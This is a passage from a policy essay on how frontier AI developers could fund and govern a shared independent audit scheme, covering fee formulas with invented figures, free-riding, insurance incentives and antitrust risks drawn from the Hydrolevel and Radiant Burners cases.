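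A larger organisation with a separate team for each developer is a reasonable compromise. It can survive the loss of one client, and its staff at one developer need not know what their colleagues have learned at another. But it needs more qualified people than most AI assessors can find. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from other organisations, for instance to examine biological risks or computer security. This would spread the work, though the specialists would have to meet the same rules on independence and confidentiality.

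Letting companies reject auditors is also risky when there are few auditors to choose from. IATA lets each airline freely reject one auditor, which does little harm because plenty of others are available. If only three organisations could audit a developer, one such rejection would remove a third of them, and probably the strictest. GNI's rule is better for this situation, because its board decides whether a member's objection to an assessor's independence is valid.

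Because auditors may hope for a job at a developer, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. But a long unpaid wait could lead a talented researcher to skip auditing and join a developer instead. The scheme could pay auditors during the wait, as some banks do when senior staff leave, and include this in the cost of an audit.

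## Dividing the cost and controlling free-riding among a few developers

Separate audit teams, repeat tests and paid waiting periods would make a shared audit scheme more expensive. The leading developers could easily afford it together, but each has some reason to let the others pay.

### When a developer joins

Joining makes financial sense for a developer if:

benefits only members receive + safety gain its joining adds for itself > fee + compliance cost

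Member-only benefits include cheaper insurance and sales to customers who insist on an audited model. The safety gain covers only what the developer gets by joining, such as an auditor finding its broken alarm before an accident. Audits of rivals also protect the developer, but it gets that protection without joining, so it has no reason to pay for it. Complying takes staff time, can delay releases and risks leaking secrets.

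The table applies this condition to six invented developers, with made-up figures in millions of dollars a year. A and B sell AI services on a huge scale, and C is the AI arm of a large technology company. D owns enormous data centres but sells little. E is a smaller company with business customers, and F lets anyone download its models. The break-even fee is a developer's benefits minus its compliance cost.

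| Developer | Member-only benefits | Own safety gain | Compliance cost | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| C | 37 | 12 | 15 | 34 |
| D | 18 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 13 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| F | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the fee is $20 million. D would get benefits worth $30 million for a total cost of $35 million, so it stays out over a $5 million shortfall. Yet auditing D might be worth $4 million to each of its five rivals, or $20 million in total, because it makes an accident that hurts them all less likely.

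A, B and C could each pay $2 million of D's fee. D would then join, and the other three would still be better off. But only D knows its real break-even fee, and once D has a discount, the others have a reason to claim that they can't afford the full fee either.

### Small groups and holdouts

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. In a small group, each member gets a large share of the benefit, so one or two may pay even if nobody else does. Members also notice when someone stops contributing, and bargaining takes less effort among a few companies than among thousands.

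Suppose the scheme costs $60 million a year for standards, staff and computing, plus $10 million for each developer it audits. Developers A and B would be willing to pay up to $85 million between them, so they could fund a scheme covering just the two of them, which would cost $80 million. By contrast, no two brokerages would be willing to fund FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, by themselves.

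Small numbers become a weakness when a single refusal can undo the scheme. This could happen if insurers trusted the scheme only when every leading developer belonged, or if A would accept a costly safeguard only when D did. D could then demand a lower fee, weaker standards or an exemption for its largest model. Olson also recognised that when a group needs every member, any of them can hold out for a better deal.

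One way to limit holdouts is a contract that takes effect only once developers with, say, 75% of the industry's training compute (the computing used to build models) have signed. Nobody would have to pay first and hope that others followed. If no developer had more than a quarter of the compute, no single refusal could block the contract, though two large developers could still block it together.

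### Three ways to divide $120 million

With all six developers as members, the invented scheme costs $120 million a year. It could charge everyone the same or use this formula:

fee = budget × (developer's revenue or training compute ÷ all members' total)

The next table gives the resulting fees in millions of dollars. Bold marks a fee above the developer's break-even point.

| Developer | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of compute | Equal fee | Fee by revenue | Fee by compute |
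|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25% | 20 | 48 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 20% | 20 | **40** | 24 |
| C | 20 | 25% | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 20% | **20** | 8 | **24** |
| E | 6 | 7.5% | **20** | 4.8 | 9 |
| F | 4 | 2.5% | **20** | **3.2** | **3** |

None of the three formulas keeps all six developers in the scheme. When some leave, the scheme saves the cost of auditing them but must spread its fixed costs over fewer members. We assume the benefits of membership stay the same.

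With equal fees, D, E and F leave. A, B and C then pay $30 million each, which all three will accept, but 30% of the industry's training compute goes unaudited.

If fees are based on compute, D and F do not take part. The other four developers pay the remaining $100 million, with A and C paying about $32 million each. The scheme then covers most of the industry, but not D, which has a fifth of the compute.

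Charging by revenue suits D and E but charges B too much. Once B and F leave, A's bill rises to $62.5 million and A leaves as well. C would then owe $50 million, so it also leaves and the scheme collapses. Different numbers would give a different result, but any small scheme with high fixed costs could collapse in the same way.

A cap on fees can prevent the collapse. The Bangladesh Accord capped its largest buyers' contributions, and the hypothetical scheme could cap each developer's fee at $34 million. A and B would each pay the cap, F would pay $1 million, and C, D and E would divide the remaining $51 million in proportion to revenue. C would pay about $28.3 million, D $14.2 million and E $8.5 million. All six would stay, although B and D would be close to leaving.

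The formula also affects who has power over the scheme. If fees are proportional to revenue, A supplies 40% of the money, and A and B together supply 73%. A could threaten to leave over a critical report, and if it left, the scheme would have to replace $48 million while saving only $10 million on A's audit. Equal fees would make this threat much weaker, since each member would supply only a sixth of the money. The capped version is in between, with A and B supplying 28% each. Giving every member one vote would not remove the problem, because A can threaten to leave without winning a vote.

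### How developers could game the formulas

Equal fees are the hardest to manipulate, though a parent company with two AI laboratories might register them as one member. Developers could also disagree about whether a start-up that uses a larger company's computers needs its own membership.

Revenue is easier to disguise. C might put an AI assistant into its office software and count most of the income as software sales. Charging by revenue also undercharges developers that keep their models to themselves. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize outside deployment. Such a company could train a very dangerous model and owe almost nothing.

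Compute probably tracks the risk better, but a developer knows far more about its own compute use than anyone else does. It could report only its final training run, omitting failed runs and experiments. It could also train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, or use more compute when the model answers questions, which a count of training compute would miss.

Charging by compute also gives developers a reason to hide training runs, which are among the things auditors most need to know about. The incentive is small, though, because hiding a tenth of its compute would save D only about $2 million, a tiny fraction of what its data centres cost. Auditors who inspect computing records could also check that each developer's fee matches the compute it used.

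Charging developers partly on revenue and partly on compute would reduce what they gain by manipulating either figure. FINRA already bases its charges on its member firms' income, staff and trades.

### Koivula and Tlaie's fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund in 2025 in which contributions would depend on capital spending. They put leading companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion and compared the resulting contributions to the average financial audit fees of S&P 500 companies.

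The proposal sets a fixed rate, 0.05% of capital spending, whereas the formulas above divide a fixed budget. A rate is simple to announce, and the fund would grow with the industry. But the fund could collect more money than it could spend on the available auditors, or lose income in an investment slump while existing models stayed just as dangerous. A developer that rents its computers could also pay less, because the cloud company that bought them may record the capital spending. A fair version would have to count rented capacity.

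Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. Philanthropists could add more.

The scheme would have several safeguards against capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to check it. The non-profit running the fund would take advice from companies and civil society, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would have to move on after a set period with one company. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

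These rules would make it harder for a company to pressure its assessor, but a sanction has little effect on a company that is already leaving the fund.

### Who else could pay

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list a wider range of payers: insurers, funds run by regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work, industry-wide levies, and combinations of these. An industry body or an independent organisation could run a levy, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy might pay for a large expansion of AI auditing.

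They recommend none of these options because evidence like Gujarat's is rare. But they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, since neither benefits from an overly favorable audit.

Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, but mainly for losses within their coverage limits. For example, an insurer that covers a developer for losses of up to $500 million would want to know whether an accident could cost $50 million or $500 million. It would have much less reason to pay auditors to find out whether the damage could reach $50 billion, because its own loss stops at the limit. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the ordinary risks of running AI systems, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers could therefore pay for part of an audit, but the scheme would need other money to investigate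 catastrophic risks.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, with its funding and board as the main protections against capture. Its money would come from varied sources. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats, and several governments could appoint and remove members. This would make it harder for developers or a single government to take over, but the body would take longer to set up than Koivula and Tlaie's fund because the governments would have to agree on how to share control. A fund could start with an independent board and add government appointees later.

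### Making it worthwhile to join and stay

At a fee of $20 million, D needed just over $5 million a year in extra benefits to join. There are several ways to close such a gap, but few exist for AI.

**Insurance terms.** Insurers could charge members less or refuse to cover outsiders, much as a nuclear plant outside INPO would struggle to get cover. In January 2026, the AI insurance market was still unsettled, with insurers that wanted to exclude AI harms often waiting for government approval while others sold special AI cover. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer large discounts to developers that undergo credible assessments, but concede that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could cause losses around the world. They also think strong liability laws are necessary. Without them, a developer might not expect to pay for the harm it causes and would have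 little reason to buy insurance.

**Purchasing rules.** Governments could refuse to buy models that haven't been audited at a specified level. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence, but it was only a proposal when they wrote. The rule would appeal to A and B, which have a lot to sell. D sells so little that it might willingly give up government contracts.

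**Legal duties.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most existing rules by requiring signatories to undergo independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but signatories that follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

A law that required audits, as some US state bills would, could help a shared scheme even if it let companies hire their own auditors. F would face its $5 million compliance cost whether or not it joined, so the $3 million fee might look cheap compared with hiring its own auditor. A legal duty is also the only one of these measures that could reach a developer with few customers, no insurance and no interest in its reputation.

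Proposals such as California's SB 813 would give certified developers some liability protection in court, which could be worth far more to a company than $5 million. Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection in return for shallow audits, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the argument for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented.

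**Exit fees.** A contract could require A to pay another year's contribution if it left. A would then be less likely to leave over one bad report, but it might also hesitate to join. The fee would have no effect on D, which never joined. US courts may refuse to enforce a fee that punishes a departing member instead of covering the scheme's losses.

**Payment in advance.** Members could deposit three years' fees at the start, which would total $360 million in the invented example. A member that left would forfeit its deposit, so the scheme could keep paying its auditors. The members' power would return as the money ran out, so they could add a year's fees every year to ensure the scheme always held at least two years' fees. Smaller members such as E might struggle to pay three years' fees at once, so they could supply a bank guarantee instead. Frontier developers do not yet have a shared scheme,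 so they have neither advance payments nor exit fees.

**Public naming** already exists in a limited form. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index grade developers, mostly on their published safety policies. A shared scheme could also publish lists of its members and of the developers that declined to join. This would cost little and might embarrass a company with a well-known brand. It would probably have little effect on D, or on F if the programmers who download F's models care mainly about capabilities.

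### What two boiler and heater cases mean for AI

Once buyers and insurers rely on a certificate, the companies that control it can hurt competitors that do not have one. US antitrust law limits their ability to do this.

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the heater manufacturer Radiant Burners sued a gas trade association and ten of its members. The association tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners said the tests were not objective, because some of its competitors influenced them, and that the association had wrongly refused to approve its burner. It also said that two gas distributors would not supply gas for use in the burner, which left people little reason to buy it.

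The Supreme Court ruled that a trial judge had wrongly dismissed the lawsuit, and it let the case continue. It did not decide whether the accusations were true, so the case does not make every refusal to certify a product illegal. The legal risk comes from combining a biased test with a refusal to supply something the competitor needs.

A body run by frontier developers could get into similar trouble. Google, one of the companies planning SAFA, also sells computing power to other AI developers. If SAFA's founders influenced a test that an open-model developer failed, and Google and other cloud companies then agreed to stop renting computers to that developer, it would have a complaint much like that of Radiant Burners.

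The other case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, which had contributed to the explosion in Mannheim. The society (ASME) wrote a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for fuel cutoffs until Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over a major customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

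A McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they wrote a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the safety code.

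After Hydrolevel complained, ASME told it in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its product. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974, but did not discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time Hydrolevel's lawsuit came to trial, the company had sold everything except its legal claim, for salvage value.

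The Supreme Court held that ASME was liable even if James and Hardin had acted only for themselves or their employers. The letter had harmed Hydrolevel because it carried ASME's reputation, and ASME was in the best position to prevent that reputation from being abused. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about what its committees did.

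The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011) stresses a balance of interests on standards committees, full disclosure of personal interests and good faith. Disclosure alone would not have been enough in the Hydrolevel case, because Hardin knew who James worked for. An AI scheme should also stop a developer's employees from interpreting a rule when the answer affects a competitor, and it should publish every interpretation with its reasons.

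### Can a scheme turn away open or small developers?

Neither case requires a scheme to certify an unsafe model. A body can refuse a developer that fails a fair test, but it should accept applications from open and small developers, explain its decision and offer an independent appeal.

The scheme should also write its test to measure safety rather than require a particular method. An appeals court in the Hydrolevel case pointed out that a boiler cutoff with a time delay could be safe if it was placed high enough above the lowest permissible water level. An open-model developer might likewise reach a safety goal by an unusual route, such as removing dangerous biological information from the training data instead of monitoring users. A test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon would let the developer show that this works, and the developer should fail if it doesn't. If the scheme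 instead required every developer to monitor its users, this developer would fail even if its model were safe.

Fees can also keep small companies out. In the invented example, E and F cannot justify an equal fee of $20 million. If customers required certification, both could argue that their larger rivals had priced them out of the market. This gives the larger members a legal reason, as well as an economic one, to offer F a low fee.

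### Auditing together and slowing down together

Developers already face a lawsuit over their public statements about safety. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* reports that the plaintiffs rely on Dario Amodei's essay and other executives' endorsements of it that day. They say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

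The suit is about the pace of development, not joint audits, but a shared scheme could also affect pace, for example by telling its members to delay their models until auditors had finished. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents as less risky than discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation. A scheme could lower its risk by having auditors report their findings and letting each developer decide alone when to release a model. But it could then no longer make its members wait, which a dangerous situation might require.

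A good safety reason may not be a complete legal defence. Courts usually judge cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits and harms to competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert warned that Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. A joint audit is easier to defend than a joint slowdown because it helps buyers compare products, which is good for competition.

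Most of the experts the Chamber quoted opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI but thought government guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether the waiver Amodei wanted would strengthen the biggest developers. Existing laws protect some joint research and standards work, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes that protection as only partial for agreements to slow development.

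Guidance was also scarce. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries.

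The developers could ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The department's acting antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The developers would have to describe the fee formula, admission rules and appeals process in some detail. A favourable letter might help persuade a court, but it would not stop a state, a subscriber or a rejected competitor from suing.
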